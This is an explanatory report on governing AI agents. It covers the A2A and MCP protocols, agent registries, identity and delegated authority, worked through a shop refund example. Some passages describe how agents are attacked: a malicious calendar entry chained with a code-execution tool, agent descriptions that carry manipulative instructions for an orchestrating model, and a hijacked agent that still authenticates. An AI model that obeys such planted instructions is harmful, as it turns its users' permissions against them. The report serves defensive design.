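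An agent card is a machine-readable document that lists an agent's name, skills, addresses and accepted login methods. The publisher puts the card at a fixed path on its own web domain, so a client that knows the domain can fetch it. Clients can use a registry to find the right domain. Since version 1.0, the current major version, the card lists one address for each technical format the agent supports, in order of preference, according to a later piece from the Agentic AI Foundation.

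The courier writes its own card, so a client has no independent assurance that the skills on it are real. The publisher can sign the card digitally. It first puts the card into a standard form, because the same content can otherwise appear with different spacing or in a different order, and then signs it with a private key. A client checks the signature with the matching public key. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists this check among the features for companies. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the courier can do what the card claims.

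After reading the card, the client sends a message. The remote agent can answer at once or open a task with its own ID. *What Is the Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Protocol?* (Totten, 2026) lists eight task states. A "submitted" or "working" task is still in progress. A task can pause as "input-required", for example when the courier needs a postcode, or as "auth-required" when it needs a further credential. It ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". The client can request the task's state, keep a connection open to receive updates, or give the agent a web address to notify. It can also request that the agent cancel the task.

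All eight states are the remote agent's reports about itself. "Completed" means the courier's agent considers the work finished. The shop can't tell from the state whether the agent checked a depot scan or guessed from the delivery schedule.

### The shop's question to the courier

In A2A 1.0, the shop's request could look like this, with explanations after the slashes:

```
A2A-Version: 1.0                   // version of the protocol
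Authorization: Bearer (token)      // the shop's credential

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",                // general request format
  "id": 1,                         // pairs the response with this request
  "method": "SendMessage",         // the operation
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "shop-5521",    // identifies this message
      "role": "ROLE_USER",         // comes from the requesting side
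      "parts": [
        { "text": "Has this return parcel reached your depot?" },
        { "data": { "parcel": "7731" } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The two parts carry the same content, one as free text and the other as structured data. The courier's agent can reply by opening a task and attach the depot scan as an artifact when it has finished.

The role field has only two values, "user" for the requesting side and another for the agent that answers. The shop's orchestrator is therefore labelled "user", as a human customer would be. The credential in the header can show that the request comes from the shop, but nothing in the message shows whether a person, a fixed program or a model decided to send it.

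The message also doesn't mention the customer, the refund or the $480. The courier doesn't need to know the price of the goods, and leaving it out protects the customer's privacy. But if the shop disclosed that a payment depended on the answer, the courier's agent might insist on a depot scan instead of giving an estimate. A2A lets the shop decide how much to explain, and any explanation goes into free text or into data fields that the two companies have agreed on.

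### Who governs the protocols

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. Core maintainers decide which proposals enter the specification. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) commit the specification to two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, with the next on March 30, 2027. Proposals that aren't ready wait for a later release.

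Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol had merged into A2A by August. Version 1.0 of A2A followed in March 2026, and that August, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced its move to the Agentic AI Foundation. One foundation now hosts both protocols, though their specifications remain separate.

Other protocols handle identity, encryption and message content differently. The Agent Network Protocol, from an open-source community, is for agents that meet on the open internet without a shared login provider. Its basic design gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a name tied to cryptographic keys that the agent's operator controls. AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that Cisco started, has a messaging layer called SLIM that delivers messages to individual agents or groups and can encrypt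 them end to end. This encryption prevents eavesdroppers from reading the messages, but also blocks any inspector placed between the agents. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol, governed by the standards body Ecma International, standardises the envelope around text and other media. It leaves the agents to interpret the contents, so an inspector can rely on fewer fixed fields.

### Required, permitted, omitted

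Anyone reconstructing the shop's $4,800 payment would want to know who sent the request, on whose behalf, within what limits and for what purpose. They would also want an ID that links the payment's steps, and proof that nobody changed the messages.

| Information | MCP, version 2026-07-28 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender identity | Recommended: the client program's name and version, which nobody verifies. Permitted: an access token | Login as the agent's card demands. The message itself gives only a role |
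| Principal | No field. An optional token can stand for the person or organisation that owns the data | No standard field |
| Limits of the delegation | Permitted: scopes in the token, which name kinds of access. No field for limits such as "$500 per refund" | Permitted: whatever the login method supports. No field in the message |
| Purpose | No field | No field, though free text can state it |
| Correlation ID | Required: a request ID, which the client may reuse later. Permitted: a trace ID covering the whole job | An ID for each task and a context ID that groups related tasks |
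| Signature | None on messages | Permitted on the agent card, none on messages |

An MCP client "should" give its name (first row), but any program can claim any name. The specification therefore warns developers not to base security decisions on this field, which is there for display and debugging.

Access tokens are stronger evidence. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an authorisation server issues the client a token, with the user's consent where there is a user, and the client attaches it to every request. The token is valid for one MCP server, which must refuse tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the tokens it receives. A stolen or misused token therefore works on only one server. But if the refund server calls a bank, it has to use a different credential, and the bank may see only the refund server, not the client or user behind the request.

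Scopes can also grow during a job. A client that lacks a permission requests a new token covering the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before. An agent that starts by reading orders and later needs to pay refunds can end up with a token for both, unless the authorisation server grants less.

The IDs in the fifth row serve different purposes. An MCP request ID matches a response to its request and has to be unique only among requests still awaiting an answer, so it can't link the steps of a refund. The optional trace ID can link them because every service on the route can copy it. A2A's task and context IDs identify the shop's dealings with one agent. If the courier's agent passes the question to a depot's agent, that opens another task with its own ID, and A2A doesn't require the courier's agent to record that the two tasks are related.

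Encryption protects messages in either protocol in transit, but unlike a signature, it leaves no proof afterwards of who sent what. If the courier denies reporting the parcel as delivered, the shop has only its own copy of the message, which it could have edited.

### What the installed software does

Developers who use the official TypeScript library for MCP have to opt in to the July 2026 version of the protocol, so updating a program doesn't necessarily switch it to the new rules, as Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains. A client that supports both versions sends its first request in the new form and falls back to the old one if the server doesn't understand it. The maintainers warn builders of monitoring tools that judging a connection by its first message would therefore misclassify one that falls back to the old version.

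The gap is wider for authorisation. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that 91.5% of MCP servers were not running the authorisation layer. It also claims that this layer has been mandatory for servers on the web since November 2025, but under the current specification authorisation is optional, and web servers that support it "should" follow the standard method. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which servers it covers. A server on a user's own computer gets its credentials from that computer and should not use the layer. A payment server on the public internet that lacked the layer would be alarming, unless its operator had built another form of access control, which the specification allows.

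Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* argues that the July changes fix real faults in how clients authenticate to servers, but that agent identity, permission for each request, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. Tigera sells security software and benefits from such gaps, but the table above supports most of its assessment, although scopes do let a server check each request if its operator uses them.

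The most specific evidence on A2A comes from one company, the cloud data firm Eon. Its engineers moved three specialist agents of their internal assistant out of its main program and connected them through A2A, so they didn't have to design a separate interface for each. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it. Both omissions affect accountability, because an agent can't apply a person's access rights without that person's identity, and users have to take an answer on trust if they can't see its sources. The engineers would still choose A2A despite these omissions.

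It is uncertain how widely companies use A2A. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations, up from about 50 a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Organisations can easily support a standard without using it, so the two numbers are compatible. MCP is far more widespread. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, report close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main libraries, although automated builds can download the same library many times a day.

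### Does a common protocol make agents easier to govern?

Supporters of a common protocol can argue that if every agent sends messages in the same form, a company can inspect them all at one gateway without writing a new inspector for each connection. This works only if the messages pass through a single point in a readable form and contain what the inspector needs.

The July version of MCP strengthens the first premise considerably. Requests over the web must now name the operation in an HTTP header, which network equipment reads before the body, and a tool call must also name its tool there. A server can also mark individual arguments for the client to copy into headers. If the shop marks the refund amount, its gateway can refuse anything above 50,000 cents without opening the body of the message. The amount must be a whole number or text, because the rules exclude decimal numbers. The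 gateway relies on the server to check that the header matches the body. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that servers reject mismatches, but if a home-made server skipped the check, a request with 48,000 in the header and 480,000 in the body would pass a gateway that read only headers, and the server would pay $4,800.

Some messages bypass network gateways because a client can start a tool on its own machine and communicate with it directly. Messages can also differ between versions of the same protocol. A2A 1.0 calls its basic operation SendMessage, whereas earlier versions called it message/send. A gateway that recognises only the new name has to block messages from older agents or let them through uninspected.

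The second premise is weaker. A gateway can check the amount against a fixed limit because it has both. It can't tell from the message that the order was for $480, that the customer asked for a refund or that a manager approved it. The faulty request for $4,800 is well-formed. A2A messages can be harder still to check because the decisive content may be free text. "The parcel arrived on Tuesday" and "The parcel should have arrived on Tuesday" are both valid messages, but only one of them justifies a refund. The gateway could ask a language model to judge the text, but the model could misread it. The shop and the courier would do better to agree on a data field for the date of the depot scan and treat a reply without it as no confirmation.

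Making agents easier to connect also creates more connections to govern. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 for ten agents and 190 for twenty. When each connection took weeks of custom work, most pairs stayed unconnected, and somebody had to justify each connection that was built. With a common protocol, a new agent can reach every compatible agent that accepts its credentials.

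Combinations of tools raise the same problem. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) discuss an attack that researchers demonstrated using a malicious event description, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Reading a calendar is harmless, and the user may have good reason to allow the code tool, but having both in one session is dangerous. A gateway that judges requests one at a time would treat both calls as permitted. It could connect them through the trace ID, but that field is optional.

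The maintainers reply that the code tool is the crucial part of this attack, and that it would be as dangerous if a developer had built it straight into the application. They concede that MCP makes such chains easier to assemble, and conclude that the risk is a property of the whole session and not of any single server. They are right about where the danger lies, so checking individual servers and messages, which a common format makes easy, isn't enough.

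One argument for optional fields is that the same protocol has a wide range of uses. A calculator on a laptop and a payment service on the internet both use it, and a login that the payment service needs would only burden the calculator. Even an optional field is useful if everyone gives it the same name. The Model Context Protocol proposal for trace IDs argues that without a documented name, different libraries would choose different ones and traces would break. The Agentic AI Foundation says the July version makes the trust relationships between clients, servers and authorisation servers more explicit and easier to verify. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) also lists agent identity among the priorities for coming releases. A2A's supporters can similarly point to extensions, such as one for payments that can carry cryptographic evidence of a customer's consent.

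These replies justify a permissive specification, but a company that adopts it can be stricter. The shop can configure its gateway to refuse any tool call without a token and a trace ID. Because the protocol specifies where both go, one rule covers every MCP server behind that gateway. That makes the rule easy to write and enforce, though someone still has to decide to write it. The shop can't impose such a rule on the courier, whose agent can comply fully with A2A and return only a sentence. If the shop wants the depot scan and a trace ID in every reply, it has to get the courier to agree to that in the contract.

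## Registries: which agents exist and which can be found

The shop can negotiate with its courier because it already knows the courier and the web domain where the courier publishes its agent card. An orchestrator that needs an unfamiliar agent has to search a registry for one that can do the job. An investigator who finds a strange name in a log would also consult a registry, but to find out whose agent it was.

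### Four kinds of list

*Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) defines an agent registry as an authoritative system that stores agents' cryptographic identifiers, descriptions of their abilities, trust information and audit logs. In practice, the word "registry" covers at least four kinds of list, and a product called a registry may contain only one of them.

| List | Question it answers | Contents in the refund example |
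|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which agents exist? | Every agent at the shop, including a forgotten test version of the payments agent |
| Catalogue | Which agents may the orchestrator use? | The orders agent, the courier's agent and the approved payments agent |
| Registry of running instances | Which copies are running now, and where? | Three copies of the payments agent, started for a busy weekend |
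| Name service | How can a caller reach the agent with this name and check that it is the right one? | The address of the courier's agent and the means to check its certificate |

The inventory should include a forgotten test version of an agent, because it may still have a working login to the payment system. The catalogue should leave that version out, because the orchestrator might otherwise call it. A shop can use a single list as both inventory and catalogue if each entry has a status and the orchestrator can look up only approved agents.

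An investigator can't tell from either list which of the three running copies sent the $4,800. That matters if one of them started with an old configuration, because restarting the other two would not fix the problem.

### Microsoft's registry in four parts

Microsoft's *Agent Registry* (2025), a chapter of its reference architecture, divides a registry into a register, a repository, a view and a monitor.

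Either agents register themselves by sending their details to an address that the registry provides, or the registry collects the details by calling each agent at a known address.

Self-registration keeps up with change because a new agent can register as soon as it starts. But it covers only agents programmed to register, and an unwanted agent could use the same address to register itself. Collection lets the registry's operator decide which agents to call, but it misses any agent whose address nobody supplied. With both methods, the agent describes itself, so collecting the details centrally doesn't make them more accurate.

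A platform can also create an agent's registry entry when it creates the agent. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry automatically appear in the company's Entra directory. Developers can still forget to register agents they write outside those tools, for example as ordinary scripts on a laptop.

Microsoft recommends a validation step during registration, and its *Multi-Agent Patterns Reference* (2025) shows one. After an administrator requests registration, the registry creates an ID and credentials for the agent, fetches a list of capabilities from it, checks the list's format and the security requirements, and stores the details. An evaluation component then sends the agent test prompts, and the registry accepts or rejects the agent based on the result. The registry therefore creates the credentials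 before it has checked anything. If the agent fails, the registry notifies it and updates the stored record, but no step cancels the credentials, so builders should add one.

The repository stores the entries. Microsoft leaves the choice of storage open but requires at least a name and a description for each agent. The name should suggest the agent's purpose, so "TravelBookingAgent" is better than "Bob". Microsoft mentions the owner only as extra information that a fuller catalogue for people might need. An entry can therefore contain everything an orchestrator needs to call an agent but no owner for an investigator to contact.

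The view lists the available agents, and more advanced versions include filters. The orchestrator requests this list and chooses agents from it. The monitor regularly calls the registered agents to check that they are running and their details are current. It doesn't repeat the test prompts, so an agent whose answers have deteriorated since registration would still pass.

### Influence through descriptions

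When an orchestrator chooses agents by name and description, whoever writes the descriptions has some influence over the choice. Suppose the shop's marketing team adds an agent that issues discount vouchers and describes it as handling "refunds, complaints and compensation of every kind", while the payments agent's description is just "issues refunds". A model that compares the two might send a complaint about broken goods to the voucher agent, and the customer would get a voucher instead of money. The marketing team would then have influenced who gets a refund, although nobody changed either agent's permissions or edited the orchestrator.

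Agents' owners have a reason to overstate what their agents can do, especially when other companies pay for the work. Changing an agent's description can redirect requests as effectively as changing the routing code, so it deserves the same review. Google lists the "pinning" of tools and specifications among the functions of its Agent Registry. Pinning usually means that callers keep using an approved version until someone accepts a new one.

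Mozley, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *DNS for AI Discovery* that a document describing an agent's capabilities may also include instructions meant to manipulate the model that reads it. These instructions could mislead the orchestrator before it calls the agent.

In *ARD Specification*, Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) propose moving the search for agents out of the model and into a separate service, mainly so that it can scale. Most models currently choose tools by reading every description in their context window, which becomes impractical with thousands of agents. A search service could also use the publisher's identity, compliance information and past use, so an exaggerated description would count for less. But the service's operator would influence which agents get work, because the orchestrator can't choose an agent that never appears in the results.

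The shop can limit both kinds of influence with a fixed rule that only the payments agent may receive requests for money. The model or the search service would then choose only among the agents the rule allows.

### One lookup in each design

The main designs differ in where a lookup starts and what it can prove.

**A private company registry** covers the agents that one organisation uses. Suppose the shop's orders agent runs on Amazon Bedrock, but the shop manages its software through Microsoft 365. Microsoft offers a preview feature that copies agents from Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce and Databricks into its own registry. An administrator chooses the platform and region, enters credentials and starts a synchronisation. The orders agent then appears alongside the shop's other agents.

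A registry that people expect only to read can also hold the authority to run and delete agents. For Bedrock, Microsoft asks for an access key with permission to invoke and delete agents as well as list them. This lets an administrator manage agents from one place, but anyone who stole the key could run or delete the orders agent.

Google's registry gives each agent a globally unique name and enforces egress policies, which restrict where agents may connect.

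**Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)** is a proposed standard for finding agents and tools across companies. Suppose the shop needs an agent that can confirm the arrival of parcels from abroad, but doesn't know which company has one. A foreign courier has put a catalogue file on its web domain, with an entry for its tracking agent. Registries run by different organisations index such files and can refer searches to one another. Under *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification (ARD)*, the shop's software finds the entry through a registry or directly on the courier's domain, verifies the publisher, and then connects to the agent using the agent's own protocol, such as A2A.

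The evidence about the publisher is in a "trust manifest", an optional part of the entry according to *ARD Trust Manifest*. It contains a cryptographic identity whose domain must match the publisher named in the entry. If the manifest is signed, the client can check the signature with a key published at the identity's address. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* warns that this check is circular if someone who can alter the catalogue can also alter what is published at that address. An intruder on the courier's web server could then replace the entry, the signature and the key together, and the check would still succeed.

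ARD covers only discovery. It leaves authentication to the protocol used by whatever the entry describes, according to a draft that an individual submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body.

**DNS-AID** uses the Domain Name System (DNS), which already translates names such as example.com into network addresses. The company Infoblox developed it, and the Linux Foundation (2026) launched it as an open project in May 2026. The shop must know the courier's domain before it can search. If it also knows the agent's name, a single DNS query can return the address, the supported protocols and the location of the agent's description. If it knows only the domain, it queries a standard name under that domain and receives a pointer to the courier's own index of agents. Mozley and colleagues leave searches based only on what an agent can do to outside directories.

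The courier can sign its DNS records, which proves that whoever controls the domain published them. It can also publish a fingerprint of the agent's certificate and a hash of the agent's description (a short code computed from the text). A client must reject a description that doesn't match the hash. Signing is only recommended unless the records include a certificate fingerprint. According to PyPI's *dns-aid* page, the project's software leaves the signature and fingerprint checks off by default, so a developer who keeps the defaults gets the lookup without this proof.

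**The Agent Name Service (ANS)** adds a kind of notary to domain names. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the registration procedure, which would work as follows for the courier's agent.

1. The courier submits its domain, the agent's version number, at least one address and a request for a certificate.
2. A registration authority checks that the courier controls the domain, for example by having it publish a code there.
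3. The authority obtains a certificate that names this version of the agent. A separate certificate covers the domain and stays the same across versions.
4. The authority records the registration in a transparency log. The log's structure exposes any later change or deletion.
5. The courier adds DNS records that point callers to the log entry.

When the shop's software connects, it can check the ordinary web certificate (the "bronze" tier), compare the certificate with a fingerprint in signed DNS records ("silver"), and confirm the registration in the log ("gold"). The tier describes the checks the client made, so two clients can reach different tiers with the same agent. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* shows people an agent's owner, version, certificates and log proof on one page.

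Courtney and colleagues explain the need for ANS with the example of a payment agent that can't tell a real supplier from an impostor with a look-alike domain. The minimum registration doesn't solve that problem, because the impostor controls the look-alike domain. It can pass the domain check, obtain the certificates and enter the log, and a client could verify it up to the gold tier. An optional field for a legal entity identifier, a standard code for organisations, would connect the domain to a company if someone verified the identifier. The shop could also take the courier's domain from their signed contract.

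One organisation may run both the registration authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that such an operator could forge entries, and propose publishing regular checkpoints of the log on an independent ledger. ANS is still a draft, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the project.

Ethereum's **ERC-8004** defines three registries on public blockchains, where anyone can add an agent without permission. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file with its description and addresses. The reputation registry stores clients' feedback, and the validation registry supports independent checks of an agent's work. The shop's software would find the courier's token, read the file and the feedback, and then connect to the listed address.

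The blockchain proves which account owns the token. The first version of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left users to check that an agent's listed domain belonged to it. A later version acknowledges that the protocol can't guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless, and relies on reputation and validation for that assurance.

| Design | What a client or operator can verify | What they take on trust |
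|---|---|---|
| Private registry | The credentials for each connected platform | The platforms' lists, and the absence of agents elsewhere |
| ARD | The publisher's domain, if the entry has a manifest | The agent's conduct and the ranking of search results |
| DNS-AID | That the domain's controller published the records, if they are signed | The agent's conduct and the organisation behind the domain |
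| ANS | Control of the domain, and which version the operator declared and when | That the declared version is the one running |
| ERC-8004 | Which account owns the entry | The description, the addresses and most of the feedback |

### Is a registered agent traceable?

Registration seems to offer a simple route to traceability. An investigator takes an agent's name from a log, finds the name in the registry and reads who owns it. For this to work whenever an agent causes harm, four premises have to hold:

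- the registry is complete;
- its entries are true;
- each entry is bound to the process that is actually running;
- other systems refuse unregistered agents.

Even inside one company, it is difficult to keep a complete list of agents. Microsoft's synchronisation covers four outside platforms, and for now an administrator has to start each run, though scheduled runs are promised for a later release. An agent created after one run is missing from the list until the next. Coding assistants also start worker agents, which may finish their work before the next run. A company could list every agent platform it pays for and still not know how many agents its staff run.

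Public registries depend on agents' owners choosing to register and on someone continuing to run the registry. The public UDDI registry, an earlier attempt to help software find other companies' web services, closed in 2006. An investigator may need an entry years after the agent acted, when the registry may have closed. ANS reduces this risk by allowing several organisations to run logs. It also provides receipts that a client can keep and verify without contacting the log. The shop would still have to save the receipt when it dealt with the courier, before it had any reason to investigate.

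The best evidence on whether registry entries are true comes from ERC-8004. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the protocol's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
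| Agents with a valid file and a live address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

About 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents (7%) had both a valid file and a live address. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid but very few led to a working agent, so checking an entry's format, as Microsoft's registration sequence does, does little to show whether the agent works. On Ethereum, 2.6% of the registration transactions created nearly half of the agents, in batches of up to 182. A large number of registrations is therefore poor evidence that many agents are in use.

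The feedback was also unreliable. A reviewer can't rate an agent that it owns or operates, but one person can open many accounts and rate it from those (a Sybil attack). Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or damaging a reputation at $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. Few feedback records were tied to a verifiable interaction. The coordinated reviewers did less damage on Ethereum than you would expect from how many there were, since most rated agents there still had feedback after those reviewers were removed. The validation registry, which could have provided independent checks, had no confirmed deployment on the main networks during the study.

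These results come from the first few months of an open registry where registration was very cheap. They show what can happen when nobody has to check entries, and a company that approves every entry should do much better. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that if a buyer's agent bases payment decisions directly on a reputation score, it may put any amount at risk, because the reputation system doesn't limit the payment.

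The third premise concerns what happens after registration. Courtney and colleagues describe how a supplier can pass a security audit and then quietly switch to another model while its address and certificate stay the same. ANS requires a new version number and a new certificate for every change to the software, but the operator has to report the change. If it doesn't, the log still shows the old version, and the old certificate still works. Courtney and colleagues claim only that ANS proves which version the operator declared and when, and they leave proof of what is running to future work.

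In the discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer similarly objected that an agent's signature in ERC-8004 or A2A does not include its language model, although a different model can make the agent behave very differently. ERC-8004 tokens can also be transferred. The registry then clears the payment address, but feedback stays attached to the agent's number, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation that someone else earned. ANS is stricter about changes of owner, because the registration authority must revoke the old registration if it detects that someone else has taken control of the domain.

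A company can keep more detailed records of agents it runs itself. If the platform that starts each copy of the payments agent also assigns it an instance number and records its model and configuration, an investigator can connect the $4,800 request to one copy. The shop can't inspect the machines that run the courier's agent, so it has to rely on the courier's declaration about that agent.

No registry can satisfy the fourth premise by itself. Leaving an agent out of a catalogue makes it harder to find, but anyone who knows its address can still try to call it, and it can still call others. FIPA penalised unregistered agents by denying them the platform's message transport. ANS also provides a way to refuse callers. When two registered agents connect, the receiving one can demand the caller's certificate and check it before accepting any request, but its operator decides whether it does.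 Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* states, "Applications still decide what a peer may do."

This premise matters most because enforcing it makes some of the others easier to satisfy. If the shop's payments service rejects every caller without a current registration, an unregistered agent can't get a refund through that service, and its developers will soon notice and register it. The registry will still omit agents that never request payments, but those agents can't send $4,800 to anyone. The shop can test the rule by having an unregistered agent request a refund in a safe copy of the system.

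An entry can be false even if the shop refuses unregistered callers, so the shop should also decide what an entry must contain before the payments service accepts it. An owner's name is the obvious requirement, but none of the five designs reliably supplies one. Microsoft treats the owner as extra information, ERC-8004 identifies an account that may belong to anyone, and the provider ID in ANS names whoever controls the domain, who may not have written the software. For its own agents, the shop can have the registry reject any entry that doesn't name an employee as the owner. The shop also has to update the entry when that employee leaves. Microsoft's monitor would not detect the departure if the agent kept returning the old name.

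## Identity and delegated authority

An investigator can phone the owner named in a registry entry, but the owner's name is little help to a payments service that has to approve or reject a payment request within seconds. The service needs to establish which agent sent the request (identity), whether the agent can prove its identity (authentication), what the agent may do (authorisation) and on whose behalf it is acting (delegation). A system can get the first three right and still pay the wrong person. For example, a genuine payments agent with a valid certificate and permission to issue refunds may be acting for a customer who has typed in somebody else's order number.

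### What an identity attaches to

"The payments agent" can mean a model, a configuration or a running copy. Thousands of other companies may use the same model. The configuration combines the model with the shop's instructions, tools and limits, and changes whenever a developer edits any of them. Running copies of one configuration read different messages and can end up behaving differently. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a hash of the model groups agents by release but can't distinguish between agents from the same release.

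In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) attach an ID to each "instance", which they define as a context window together with the user who opened it, or roughly one chat session. A single running copy of the payments agent that serves forty customers therefore contains forty instances. Chan and colleagues chose this level because two sessions with the same system can differ greatly if the users give different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of the sessions. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one plane but also leads to information about every plane of that type.

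One proposed identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The system part lets an operator find every session that uses a faulty model, and the instance part lets the operator block one session while leaving the others running. The system part should change if the developer replaces or fine-tunes the model. A conversation keeps its ID when the user closes and reopens it, but regenerating an answer creates a new instance with a link to the old one.

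Sub-agents also need links to the agents that start them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) gives each sub-agent its own ID and a verifiable link to its parent. In a hypothetical case from Chan and colleagues, an agent starts sub-agents with several providers to make scam calls, and the police follow such links back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could trace network addresses instead, so the links might only save time. A user can also break a link by manually copying the conversation into a new session.

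An ID is useful as evidence only if it is hard to fake. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption protects against the first attack and a digital signature against the second. The third is harder to prevent because anyone who receives an ID can copy it. The agent's software therefore has to prove that it holds something a copier lacks, usually a private key. This proof authenticates the software but doesn't verify the model's behaviour, so an agent can still log in after a planted instruction has taken over its model.

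Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate. One reason for caution is that a detailed record of one instance's activity could reveal its user, and another is that investigators who trust IDs too much could accuse an innocent person whose ID somebody copied.

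### From a login to a delegation

If a user pastes a credit card number into an agent's instructions and asks it to stay within a budget, the limit depends entirely on the model following instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes that the user instead give the agent a credential. The seller could check it to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

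Their design extends OAuth, the standard behind MCP's access tokens, and OpenID Connect, which adds a signed statement of who has logged in. It uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the same as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include documentation, such as tasks it can't do.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two tokens and sets the permissions and an expiry time.

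The delegation token refers to one agent's ID, so a service that checks all three can refuse it when a different agent presents it. However, with this design users may have to sign in separately for each service, and the login provider can see which services the agent visits. As a more private alternative, South and colleagues suggest signed credentials that the agent can present directly to a service, but the software for handling expiry and withdrawal is less mature.

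Microsoft calls identity "the control plane" of its Azure AI Foundry platform and claims it provides "auditable accountability for every action an agent takes". But a login can show only which agent acted, not who is responsible for the action or whether the agent used its authority for the right customer.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, describes how a program with legitimate permissions can do damage on behalf of someone who has none. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

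A customer entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to a compiler that "serves two masters". It had authority from both the customer and Tymshare but could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Adding more checks would not have worked well, because the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file, and customers sometimes had good reason to write to other directories. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, so that opening the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

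Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write to the file it identified. A customer who knew only the billing file's name would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems are fundamentally different from ordinary access control, in which the system looks up what each program may do.

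### The refund as an intersection

Like the compiler, the payments agent has two principals, the shop that runs it and the customer whose request it carries out.

Suppose the customer's order is number 2206. Each possible refund is a pair (*o*, *x*), where *o* is the order and *x* the amount in dollars. Three parties each permit a set of refunds:

- *C* = {(*o*, *x*) : *o* = 2206 and *x* > 0}, because the customer may claim only on their own order
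- *S* = {(*o*, *x*) : 0 < *x* ≤ 500}, because the shop allows automatic refunds up to $500
- *P* = {(*o*, *x*) : 0 < *x* ≤ 10,000}, because the payments account has that limit

A refund should go ahead only if it belongs to all three sets:

*C* ∩ *S* ∩ *P* = {(2206, *x*) : 0 < *x* ≤ 500}

If the payments agent relies on its own permission, the only condition is *P*, so it can pay up to $10,000 on any order.

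| Request | In *C*? | In *S*? | In *P*? | Result with the intersection | Result with *P* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480 on order 2206 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid | Paid |
| $4,800 on order 2206 | Yes | No | Yes | Refused | Paid |
| $480 on another customer's order | No | Yes | Yes | Refused | Paid |
| $500 on order 2206 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid | Paid |

The amount in the last row is still $20 too high, because the order cost $480. The payments service could remove that error by checking the order total in the shop's database, which would add a fourth set.

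These sets have to describe what each party may cause to happen. If *C* contained only the payments a customer could make unaided from the shop's account, both it and the intersection would be empty, and the shop could never pay a refund. Hardy's compiler also needed authority that its customers lacked, because it had to write to a statistics file they couldn't touch. An agent should therefore use the intersection for whatever it does at a customer's request and its own authority for its own duties, such as writing to an audit log, and its software has to keep the two kinds of authority separate.

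If an employee approves an $800 refund, that employee's limit replaces *S* in the calculation. The payments service needs proof of the approval, because otherwise any agent could claim to have approval.

### How a token records the chain

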